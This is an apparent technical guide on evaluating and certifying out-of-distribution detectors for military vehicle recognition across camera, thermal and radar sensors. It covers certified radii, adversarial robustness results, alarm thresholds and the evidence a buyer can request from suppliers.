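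Neither the L2 ball nor the L-infinity ball contains the other. An L2 ball of radius 0.12 lets a single value change by 31 grey levels, compared with 2.6 for the L-infinity ball. If all 3,072 values change equally, the L2 ball allows only 0.55 grey levels per value, while the L-infinity ball still allows 2.6. For independent random noise, the two are almost equally strict, with limits of 0.54 and 0.59 grey levels.

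σ sets the amount of noise that the defence adds, but a buyer could also mistake it for the amount of sensor noise that the certificate covers. At σ = 0.12, the added noise has a standard deviation of 30.6 grey levels. Sensor noise of 5 grey levels would raise the total only to 31.0, so it should barely change the smoothed score on average. But it would also move the image a distance of about 1.1, nine times the useful radius, so the certificate would not apply.

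### Cameras, thermal imagers and radars

| Sensor | Changes that can fit a small ball | Changes that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Rounding, very faint noise, a brightness offset of up to two grey levels | Haze, blur, shifts, new viewpoints, occlusion, stickers |
| Thermal imager | Very faint noise, a small calibration offset | Engine heat, sunshine, gain drift of several per cent |
| Radar | Small calibration errors, if the image uses a logarithmic scale | Speckle, new viewing angles, new ground, added reflectors |

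In camera images, occlusion and patches change a few pixels by a large amount. A branch that covers 100 pixels of a hull and darkens each from 0.8 to 0.2 moves a greyscale image a Euclidean distance of 6, which is 50 times the useful L2 radius. A new viewpoint is worse because it can reveal a different side of the vehicle and change nearly every pixel that shows it.

For a thermal imager whose scale from 0 to 1 spans 20 °C, a radius of 0.01 corresponds to 0.2 °C. A calibration offset can be that small, but if a tank's engine warms its deck by 10 °C, the deck's pixels change by 0.5. The same tank may therefore look quite different an hour after starting. Automatic contrast control can also change pixel values while the vehicle's temperature stays the same. If a fire enters the scene and the scale widens to 25 °C, a pixel at 0.8 drops to 0.64.

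Radar images contain speckle, a graininess caused by echoes from many small reflectors within a pixel reinforcing or cancelling each other. Speckle is multiplicative, so brighter areas vary more. On uniform ground, the amplitude in a single radar image has a standard deviation of about 52% of its mean. For ground with a mean amplitude of 0.2, that is 27 grey levels, about 50 times the change allowed within the ball of radius 0.01.

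A logarithmic scale turns multiplication into addition. If the scale from 0 to 1 spans 60 decibels, a radius of 0.01 equals 0.6 decibels, or about 7% in amplitude. A uniform calibration error of 0.5 decibels then fits inside the ball, but speckle, with a standard deviation of about 5.6 decibels, still does not. The speckle pattern would repeat almost exactly on a second pass along the same track, but it changes with the viewing angle.

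The viewing angle also changes the vehicle's own echoes. Shaya trained networks on the 40 civilian vehicles at some depression angles (how steeply the radar looks down) and tested them at others. Each network had 230 training images per vehicle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Guessing would give 2.5%. Spreading the 230 images over more angles did not help.

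Accuracy on vehicles without training images at the test angle was lower when most other vehicles had such images. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy was 22.4% when no vehicle had them. When most did, accuracy on the rest fell to 9.0%.

Changing the ground in the images causes a similar failure. In another of Shaya's experiments, accuracy fell from 96.8% in the training scenes to 22.8% in new ones. Removing the ground from every image raised accuracy in new scenes to 30.8%, so the ground had caused some of the errors. SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, did no better, with 16.8% accuracy on full images in new scenes. These experiments, too, measured only whether the predicted labels were correct.

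An opponent can also change the echoes deliberately. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that add simulated bright reflectors to MSTAR vehicles. One reflector cut a classifier's accuracy from 90.0% to 59.2%, and three cut it to 30.5%. A real metal reflector of this kind could change a few pixels by almost the full range, so the altered image would fall outside any small ball around the original.

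### Covering a larger change with many small balls

Certificates for several small balls can together cover a larger change if a formula describes that change. Suppose the brightest value in an image of the eleventh vehicle is 0.8. Changing the gain by 0.0125 moves no value by more than 0.01, so the certificate for one version of the image covers a gain interval of width 0.025. Eight versions, with gains of 0.9125, 0.9375 and so on up to 1.0875, cover every gain from 0.9 to 1.1. If all eight certificates are below the alarm threshold, no gain error of up to 10% can make the system accept the image.

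The same reasoning applies to haze and shifts. With the edge from 0.1 to 0.9, 12 versions cover every level of haze that lets between 70% and 100% of the light through, and 40 cover a shift of up to one pixel in one direction. Covering gain and shift together takes at least 8 × 40, or 320 versions, and in practice more, because the two changes share the allowance of 0.01. With interval bounds, each certificate takes about as much computation as two runs of the network, so even a thousand certificates would take less than the 10,000 noisy copies used for smoothing.

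The chain fails if even one certificate is weak, and a detector whose bounds are already close to the threshold will probably produce a weak one. The method also needs a way to compute each intermediate image, but a single radar image does not contain enough information to calculate how the vehicle would look from another angle.

### Smoothing over gain, shifts and blur

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that randomized smoothing with ordinary Gaussian noise certifies only L2 balls, and that other noise distributions can certify regions of other shapes. Transformation-specific smoothing goes further by averaging over random physical changes instead of noise in each pixel.

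For gain, the detector multiplies the whole image by a random factor e^η, where η is Gaussian with standard deviation τ, and averages the scores. Two gain changes in a row are equivalent to one larger gain change, so the earlier smoothing bound applies to the logarithm of the gain. If p is the averaged confidence of the unaltered outlier and g is the gain error, then

$$\text{averaged confidence after the change} \;\le\; \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{|\ln g|}{\tau}\Big)$$

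With p = 20% and τ = 0.2, the limit is 37.6% for every gain from 0.9 to 1.1. The calculation requires software that keeps values above 1 instead of clipping them. Changing the gain does not blur or hide any detail, because all the pixels change together.

A uniform brightness offset works the same way, and so does a shift if pixels that leave one side of the image re-enter on the other. Blur needs a different random distribution, because a second blur cannot undo the first. Rotation is harder, since interpolation between pixels makes two small rotations differ slightly from one large one, and the proof has to allow for that error.

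Transformation-specific smoothing was designed to certify the labels of familiar images. The formula for gain holds for any score between 0 and 1, so a supplier could apply it to outliers, but published label certificates do not show how well that would work.

### Bounding the effect of a patch

A different kind of averaging limits the effect of a sticker or other small patch. The network receives only one vertical band of the image at a time, and the system averages its confidence over all positions of the band. In an image 128 pixels wide, with bands 20 pixels wide that wrap around the edges, a patch 10 pixels wide can touch at most 29 of the 128 bands. Whatever its pattern, the patch can raise the average confidence by at most 29/128, or 22.7 percentage points, so an outlier with an average confidence of 30% would stay below 53%.

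Certified patch defences have mostly used such counting arguments to protect labels, but this bound also applies to outliers. Its weakness is that each band shows only part of the vehicle. On MSTAR, using bands might also encourage the network to rely on the ground around the vehicle.

### A certificate for signals stretched in time

*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) presents a certificate made specifically for anomaly detection in time series. (This Liu is not either of the two mentioned earlier.) It uses dynamic time warping (DTW), which aligns two signals by stretching or compressing time before measuring the difference between them. In the paper's illustration, a small shift in time raises the ordinary distance between two signals from 0.2 to 1.4, while the DTW distance stays at 0.2. The method does not apply to single images, but it might suit a seismic or acoustic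 sensor that records passing vehicles.

The detector takes the median anomaly score of 1,000 noisy copies of a signal. Median smoothing gives a Euclidean radius r within which the decision cannot change. To convert r into a dynamic time warping (DTW) radius, let R be an upper bound on the Euclidean distance that shifts in time alone can move the signal. A signal within DTW distance e of the original is then at most R + e away in Euclidean distance, so the decision cannot change as long as e is no larger than r − R.

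The paper gives a larger radius:

$$e = \sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M$$

where M is the largest contribution to R from any single time step. This formula is too generous, because it assumes that the rest of the change falls on one time step, whereas an attacker can spread it over many. Take a signal that alternates between 0 and 0.05 for 50 steps, with r = 0.5. Then R is 0.354 and M is 0.05, so the formula gives 0.307, while r − R is only 0.146. Now let an attacker reverse the alternation and widen it to run between 0.08 and −0.03. The DTW distance is at most 0.24, inside the supposedly safe radius, but the Euclidean distance is 0.57, outside the range that smoothing covers.

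The reported radii are therefore too large, but the share of signals with a certificate is unaffected because the two formulas give a radius of zero for exactly the same signals. That share ranged from 10.6% to 99.9% across the datasets and detectors. A buyer should not judge a detector by its certificates alone, because the detector with the highest share, which was for credit card fraud, had an F1 score of 0.003. The F1 score combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that are correct. On water data, another detector had certificates for 99.5% of signals and kept its original F1 score of 0.51.

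This certificate guarantees that, within the proved radius, an attacker can neither hide an anomaly nor turn a normal signal into an alarm. The certificates for GOOD and ProoD do not cover both kinds of error.

### Unfamiliar vehicles in radar images

Most experiments with unfamiliar targets have used unaltered images. The seven-vehicle MSTAR classifier from *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* comes closest to the running example. Its feature extractor learned from about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, 90% of them showing ships. The same images also served as the training outliers. The table gives the AUC with 25 labelled images per vehicle.

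| Outliers | Basic classifier | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Three held-out MSTAR vehicles | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 68.3% | 97.3% |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 52.5% | 87.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2% | 95.8% |
| Uniform noise | 21.3% | 99.5% |

Outlier exposure made a large difference for simulated vehicles, digits and noise, but added only 2.3 points for real vehicles the classifier had never seen. With one labelled image per vehicle, the AUC for held-out vehicles was 56.0%, close to chance.

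The same work shows how a change of viewing angle interferes with detection. The classifier was trained on images taken at an elevation of 17 degrees. At 30 degrees, known vehicles scored about as low as held-out ones. A threshold that caught most new vehicles would therefore also flag most known ones at the new angle. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) isolates this problem with a test set of two of the ten MSTAR vehicle types at 30 degrees, so only the viewing angle is new.

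Other researchers have tried many detection methods on MSTAR. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) lists support vector machines with calibrated probabilities, comparisons between feature distributions, generative networks and a form of outlier exposure that uses attacked images. It criticises these methods for ignoring the physics of radar echoes.

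Brignac and colleagues tested randomized smoothing on 500 MSTAR images, 50 for each of ten vehicles. The result is discouraging for certifying a radar classifier without retraining it for noise.

| Defence | No attack | PGD, 0.001 | PGD, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise σ = 0.002 | 99.5% | 59.6% | 0.0% |
| Noise σ = 0.01 | 28.9% | 24.1% | 10.9% |
| Ten synthetic views | 94.7% | 95.5% | 94.2% |

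The figures are accuracies on familiar vehicles. The paper does not state its pixel scale, so the attack sizes cannot be converted into grey levels, but they can be compared with the noise. With σ = 0.002 and 100 noisy copies, the largest possible certificate at the usual failure probability has a radius of 0.003. Changing each of 16,384 pixels by 0.001 moves an image by 0.128, about 43 times as far. Five times as much noise would enlarge the radius but ruins the classifier.

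The last row shows the team's own defence, which uses a generative model to redraw the vehicle from several angles and takes a vote. This is an interesting use of viewing angle, but it has no certificate. Brignac and colleagues also left attacks designed against the whole defence to future work, so the high accuracies are provisional. The method is particularly risky for a vehicle of an eleventh type, because a generator trained on ten types might redraw it as one of them.

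### Unfamiliar ships, and vehicles in infrared

The closest thing to a test of distance-aware detection on radar data is a study of ship classification. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) froze six pretrained networks and trained a small classifier on two of three ship types, with the third as the outlier. They compared three outlier scores: low confidence, the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average, and the variation in predictions under dropout. The table gives the best AUC among the six networks for each score.

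| Dataset and unfamiliar ship | Confidence | Feature distance | Dropout variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip, cargo | 62.9% | 59.6% | 51.7% |
| FUSARShip, fishing | 42.1% | 66.3% | 49.0% |
| FUSARShip, tanker | 42.5% | 87.9% | 50.2% |
| OpenSARShip, cargo | 45.8% | 57.9% | 49.8% |
| OpenSARShip, fishing | 75.0% | 82.9% | 52.0% |
| OpenSARShip, tanker | 58.4% | 48.0% | 51.5% |

Feature distance beat confidence in four of the six cases, which somewhat supports distance-aware methods on radar. But its results ranged from 87.9% for tankers in one dataset to 48.0% for tankers in the other. The figures also overstate the performance a supplier could expect, because a supplier would have to choose a network before knowing which one does best on the unfamiliar ship. Dropout stayed near chance, probably because it affected only the small classifier on top of the frozen network.

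The two datasets come from different satellites, with resolutions of about 1.5 and 20 metres, so Awais and colleagues could also test a change of sensor. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the three ship types. The network that did best within FUSARShip scored 73.4% there but 36.8% on OpenSARShip, where guessing would give 33.3%. One network trained on OpenSARShip and tested on FUSARShip had an ordinary accuracy of 64.5%, but only because it called almost every ship a cargo ship.

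For infrared, Safaei and colleagues used DSIAC, a collection of visible and thermal images of eight vehicle types, including the T-72 and BTR-70. They tested three random splits of the types, each with five for training and three treated as unknown. Their method adds a yes-or-no classifier for each known type. If the main classifier labels an image a T-72, the T-72 classifier accepts or rejects that label. The table gives the AUC for plain confidence, then for the new method.

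| Distance to the vehicle | Visible images | Thermal images |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 96.1% / 98.6% | 94.3% / 96.3% |
| 2,000 m | 89.4% / 93.3% | 94.9% / 96.2% |
| 3,000 m | 89.7% / 92.0% | 86.1% / 87.5% |

Even plain confidence did well at 1,000 metres, so unfamiliar vehicles are not always hard to detect. At 3,000 metres the thermal AUC was about eight points lower, and the new method's advantage was much smaller than the standard deviation between runs (8.6 points). The results separate images by distance but not by engine temperature, weather or calibration.

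None of these radar and infrared experiments tests SNGP or gives a certified bound for an unfamiliar target. Such bounds appear to be rare for radar, if any exist, so a supplier who claims one for a vehicle system should be able to show the calculation on its own sensor's images.

### What a small ball is good for

Small-ball certificates still protect against a real threat. Someone with access to the link between sensor and classifier, or to the stored files, could change every value by two grey levels without an analyst noticing. Changes of that size were enough to defeat outlier exposure. If the certified bound for a tested image is below the alarm threshold, no such change to that image can defeat the detector.

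An attacker who can rewrite a file freely could replace the picture of the eleventh vehicle with a real picture of a T-72, and no detector could catch the swap. The certificate matters when something prevents such a swap, such as an analyst who looks at accepted images or a second sensor whose picture has to match.

Small balls are also useful for testing brittleness. If an attack succeeds with changes of 0.01, the detector is vulnerable under every broader threat model that includes those changes, so a buyer can reject it before paying for field trials. Passing the test is much less informative, because a detector can have a tight certificate around an image taken at 17 degrees and still fail on the same vehicle at 30 degrees.

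## Setting the alarm threshold and the acceptance criteria

The AUC summarises how a detector ranks inputs across all possible thresholds, but a deployed system uses one threshold. Two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently at that threshold. Suppose detector A scores 80% of outliers below every familiar vehicle and the other 20% above every familiar vehicle. Detector B scores every outlier above the lowest 20% of familiar vehicles and below the rest. Both have an AUC of 80%. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar vehicles, A misses 20% of the outliers and B misses all of them.

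In real tests, too, the detector with the higher AUC can miss more outliers at the chosen threshold. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and unaltered CIFAR-100 images as outliers, Meinke and colleagues measured an AUC of 91.1% for outlier exposure and 89.8% for ProoD. At the 95% threshold, outlier exposure missed 52.2% of the outliers and ProoD missed 48.0%. Both detectors therefore missed about half of the outliers despite AUCs of about 90%.

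### What an operator sees in 10,000 detections

Suppose the vehicle system makes 10,000 detections, of which 1% show unfamiliar vehicles. The threshold accepts 95% of familiar vehicles, and the detector misses 20% of unfamiliar ones. The last column assumes that the certified miss rate is 100%, about the level of ProoD's certified limits, and that an attacker achieves it.

| Outcome | 20% missed | 100% missed |
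|---|---|---|
| Familiar vehicles accepted | 9,405 | 9,405 |
| False alarms | 495 | 495 |
| Unfamiliar vehicles flagged | 80 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar vehicles missed | 20 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 13.9% | 0% |
| Unfamiliar share of accepted images | 0.21% | 1.05% |

Even without an attack, only about one flag in seven is correct. At one minute per flag, the analyst spends over nine and a half hours checking 575 images to find 80 unfamiliar vehicles. In the last column, the analyst checks 495 images and finds no unfamiliar vehicles, so the accepted images contain a slightly larger share of them than the original 10,000 did.

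A certified miss rate of 100% means that the proof rules out none of the 100 possible misses, not that all 100 will occur. The practical risk depends on how many images an opponent can alter. If the opponent can alter only ten of the 100 images of unfamiliar vehicles, the expected number of misses is at most 28, counting all ten altered images and 20% of the other 90.

The share of correct flags also depends on how common unfamiliar vehicles are. If π is their share of all detections, m the miss rate and a the false alarm rate, then

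$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)\,a}$$

The share of alarms that are caused by unfamiliar vehicles depends on π, the proportion of vehicles that are unfamiliar. With the same detector and threshold, this share is 64% when π is 10% and 1.6% when π is 0.1%. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) treats π as unknown in defining the detection problem. A buyer should also treat it as unknown and calculate the analyst's workload for a range of values.

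### Choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the supplier usually doesn't know. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a chemical alarm whose developers are rewarded for catching attacks. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that false alarms may make the device unusable. The department adds that developers generally cannot determine on their own which errors a mission can tolerate.

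The next table gives three possible thresholds for the 10,000 detections. The miss rates are illustrative.

| Familiar vehicles accepted | False alarms | Unfamiliar vehicles missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 990 | 12 | 8.2% |
| 95% | 495 | 20 | 13.9% |
| 99% | 99 | 45 | 35.7% |

Of the three thresholds, 99% is best if one miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, 95% if it is as bad as 50, and 90% if it is as bad as 100. The usual 95% is a convention for comparing papers and isn't tailored to any particular mission.

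Some false alarms are useful because the low-scoring image may show a T-72 that the classifier would have called a T-62. Krumpl and colleagues therefore measure detection separately for familiar images that the classifier labels correctly and those it mislabels. A buyer can split the 495 false alarms the same way to see how many prevented a wrong report.

The threshold has a sampling error. If the supplier sets it with 1,000 familiar images, the true false alarm rate could easily lie between 3.6% and 6.4%, which means 361 to 629 expected false alarms instead of 495. With 10,000 images, the range narrows to between 453 and 537. These images must be separate from the training data, as Zargarbashi and colleagues also require for calibrating their certificates. A network tends to be more confident about images it was trained on, so a threshold based on them would be too high and cause extra false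 alarms. The images used to set the threshold should also cover the sensor conditions expected in service.

With randomized smoothing, the operator can build a certified margin into the threshold. With noise of σ = 0.12 and an attack of Euclidean length 0.06, an outlier with a smoothed confidence below 80% cannot rise above Φ(0.842 + 0.5), or 91.0%. If the operator accepts only images above 91.0%, no such attack can get an outlier accepted unless the unaltered image already scored at least 80%. The certified miss rate at the higher threshold is therefore no worse than the ordinary miss rate at 80%, apart from sampling error. However, the higher threshold also causes a false alarm for every familiar vehicle that scores between 80% and 91.0%.

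Another option with ProoD is to let its discriminator raise alarms on its own. In Meinke and colleagues' test with animals as the familiar classes and cars as the outliers, the combined detector missed none of the unaltered cars, but its certified limit on the miss rate for altered cars was 100%. The discriminator alone missed 51.7% of the unaltered cars, with a certified limit of 63.7% for altered ones. A system that flagged an image whenever either score fell below its own 95% threshold would miss none of those unaltered cars and at most 63.7% of the altered ones. Its false alarm rate would be between 5% and 10%, or 495 to 990 false alarms in the example. The 63.7% limit is still a weak guarantee, but it is more useful to an operator than a limit of 100%.

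### Choosing the test outliers

Krumpl and colleagues tested detectors on eight sets of outliers in four groups. A vehicle test could use the same groups:

| Group | Their outliers, for a classifier of ImageNet photographs | Equivalent for the vehicle system |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Objects similar to the trained classes | Other tanks and personnel carriers |
| Far | Other plants and animals, textures, general photographs | Civilian lorries, buildings, farm machinery |
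| Extreme | Handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing | Images from a different kind of sensor |
| Synthetic | Artificial images that imitate faults such as sensor failure | Blank frames, missing lines, corrupted files |

The near group should count most in the decision because it contains the vehicles most likely to cause a wrong report. The test should still include the other groups, because results across the detectors and networks in the study varied more on the extreme and synthetic outliers than on the near ones. A buyer therefore cannot assume that every detector handles the apparently easy cases.

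The study compared 21 detection scores on 56 networks that shared one architecture and one set of training images but differed in how they were trained. No score was best for all the networks. Detection improved with classification accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard network (rank correlation 0.38), then declined slightly as accuracy rose further (−0.08). High accuracy on known vehicles is therefore poor evidence of good detection.

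The supplier must hold back whole vehicle types for testing, not just individual images. If the network trained on some images of a rocket launcher as an outlier, its results on other images of the same launcher are weak evidence of how it will handle a new vehicle. The held-back types must also not be used to choose the threshold, ProoD's bias shift or any other setting. The pretraining data also needs checking, since a large collection of unlabelled images may contain the test vehicles.

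Official rules on independent data help but are not quite sufficient. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, requires an independent test set that shares no instance with the developers' data and that the developers never receive. A new photograph of a rocket launcher that already appears in the developers' data would meet this requirement. A buyer should therefore also require the set to include vehicle types absent from all the developers' data.

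The manual also requires the independent set to contain out-of-distribution samples, to demonstrate robustness to changing conditions. This use of "out-of-distribution" is broader than the one used for detection. A T-72 in snow may be out of distribution in the manual's sense, but the system should still recognise it, whereas it should flag an eleventh vehicle in any weather. The two kinds of image need separate results because flagging is correct only for the second.

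### What 1,000 outliers can establish

Suppose a detector has certificates below the alarm threshold for 900 of 1,000 test outliers. If the calculation is exact, these certificates prove, with no sampling error, that no attack inside the ball can succeed on those 900 images. A new image from the same source as the test images has an estimated chance of about 90% of having such a certificate, give or take 1.9 percentage points. The 900 proofs can't be used to estimate this chance for an image of a vehicle unlike any in the test.

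An ordinary miss rate has a similar error. With n independent outliers and a measured miss rate m, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}$$

If a detector misses 200 of 1,000 outliers, the standard error of its miss rate is 1.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 17.5% to 22.5%. With only 100 outliers and the same miss rate, the interval would be about 12% to 28%. The acceptance rule should allow for this error, because a detector whose true miss rate is slightly above 20% can easily score 20% or less by luck. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 20%, the detector must miss no more than about 178 of the 1,000.

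These calculations assume that the images are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose the 1,000 images show ten unfamiliar vehicle types, with 100 images of each, and the miss rates of the types have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard error of the average is then 20/√10, or 6.3 points. With ten types, the 95% interval for an average miss rate of 20% runs from about 6% to 34%. More images of the same ten types would barely narrow the interval. A tester with a fixed budget should usually include more vehicle types, with fewer images of each, and report the miss rate for every type alongside the average.

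### Comparing the approaches

The accuracy column compares each method with an ordinary network in the same or a closely matched experiment. The GOOD and ProoD figures are for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.01.

| Approach | What is proved for outliers | Region covered | Change in clean accuracy | Training outliers | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | Nothing | None | About zero | Needed | One run per image |
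| ACET, ATOM | Nothing | None | −1 to −9 points | Needed | Attacks throughout training |
| CCU | Limit on confidence | Far from the data, and some ellipsoids | −2.6 points on CIFAR-100 | Needed | One run and two density formulas |
| GOOD | Limit on confidence | L-infinity ball | −7.6 points | Needed | Long training; about two runs per certificate |
| ProoD | Limit on confidence | L-infinity ball, and far from the data | About zero | Needed | A second, small network; about two of its runs per certificate |
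| Randomized smoothing | Limit on the averaged score | L2 ball | Depends on the noise | Not needed | Often 10,000 runs per certificate, and many per image in use |
| SNGP | Nothing usable in practice | None | −0.1 point | Not needed | One run, about 1.6 times as long |

DISTRO has ProoD's L-infinity certificate and adds the cost of running a diffusion model on every image.

Training time need not rule out ProoD. On CIFAR, Meinke and colleagues spent 16 hours training the discriminator and a little over four hours training the classifier on one graphics card. For the larger photographs of Restricted ImageNet, the discriminator took 44 hours on one card and the classifier about 15 hours on four. A radar supplier may have more trouble finding suitable training outliers than paying for the computing time.

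### What US military test guidance asks for

US guidance treats certified bounds as one possible source of evidence. In its February 2025 guidebook for AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense advises testers to assess average and worst-case performance separately. Ordinary test designs interpolate between tested points, but a network's output may change sharply between them. The department therefore recommends searching for failures with adversarial tests, and adds that formal methods can "in some cases" bound a trained model's worst-case errors.

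The guidebook also describes two limits on such proofs. One verification tool had proved safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, which is small by current standards. Most formal methods also assume exact arithmetic, while networks compute with rounded numbers. Unless the calculation accounts for rounding, a certificate of 79.99% against a threshold of 80% therefore deserves less trust than one of 70%.

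Manual 5000.101 took effect in December 2024. Its provisions on AI models include evaluating robustness to adversarial inputs and testing under attack, but they do not require a certified bound. The manual mainly covers supervised learning, the usual way to train a vehicle classifier.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) includes formal verification, adversarial testing and automated outlier search among its methods. It applies to systems that act physically without continuous human control, and excludes decision aids that do not act. It would therefore cover a recogniser inside an autonomous weapon, but not the same recogniser used only to advise an analyst.

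The guidance discusses detection of unfamiliar inputs mainly as part of runtime assurance, where a monitor decides during operation whether to trust the network or switch to a safer alternative. The Department of Defense suggests in its AI guidebook that the monitor could check whether an input lies outside the range of the training, validation and test data, and whether the output is sensitive to very small changes to the input. An OOD detector performs the first check, and a certificate computed around the incoming image could help with the second.

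In the vehicle system, the analyst is the safer alternative to the network. The department advises testers to check that the monitor recognises in real time when the network is unreliable, and that a human alternative does not fail through fatigue, inattention or slow responses. A test that counts only detected outliers would not measure how 495 false alarms affect the analyst's attention. The acceptance trial should therefore include a realistic stream of familiar vehicles and measure how often the analyst handles a flag correctly.

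A buyer who wants a certified bound should therefore specify the norm, radius, threshold and maximum certified miss rate in the contract. A strict limit on that rate would probably exclude every detector in the table. The buyer may instead accept a detector based on its miss rates for unaltered and attacked outliers, and use it only where other controls make it difficult to tamper with images.

### The evidence to request

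Access has to be part of the contract, because the Department of Defense notes that the government sometimes cannot query a model separately from the system around it. Checking interval bounds requires the network's weights, while checking a smoothing certificate requires only the network's scores. The supplier should hand over:

- the exact version of the network that will enter service, with the code that computes its scores and certificates;
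- the threshold, and the number and source of the familiar images used to set it;
- the number of false alarms at that threshold, for each known vehicle and sensor condition;
- the number of misses for each unfamiliar vehicle type, on unaltered images, under attack and according to the certificates;
- the norm and radius of the certified region, in the sensor's own units;
- the individual certificates for the test outliers, so that the buyer can apply a different threshold;
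- a record of the attacks, including those that failed;
- accuracy on familiar vehicles with and without the detector;
- a data card that lists the sources of all training images and outliers, how the supplier processed them, and any synthetic images;
- a model card that describes the intended use and known weaknesses;
- the tests that the supplier will repeat after each retraining.

The buyer should then run the detector on a set of outliers that the supplier has never seen. If the results are much worse than the supplier's, the supplier's outliers were probably too easy or too similar to the training data.

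Some claims are weak enough to question before any trial. If a supplier calls a detector "certified" without giving a radius, the proof may cover only changes smaller than the sensor's rounding error. A radius is also hard to interpret if the supplier doesn't state the norm.

Results on noise alone can be misleading, because the guarantee may be much weaker on realistic outliers. For one version of GOOD trained on CIFAR-10, Meinke and colleagues found a guaranteed AUC of 86.1% with uniform noise as the outliers, but only 48.1%, which is below chance, with CIFAR-100 photographs. If a supplier quoted only the first figure, it would be accurate, but the buyer would not learn how weak the guarantee was on realistic outliers.

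If the guaranteed AUC is below 50%, the buyer should judge the detector on its results under attack and pay nothing extra for the certificate. If it is above 50%, the buyer should still check further, because detector B at the start of this section had an AUC of 80% and missed every outlier.
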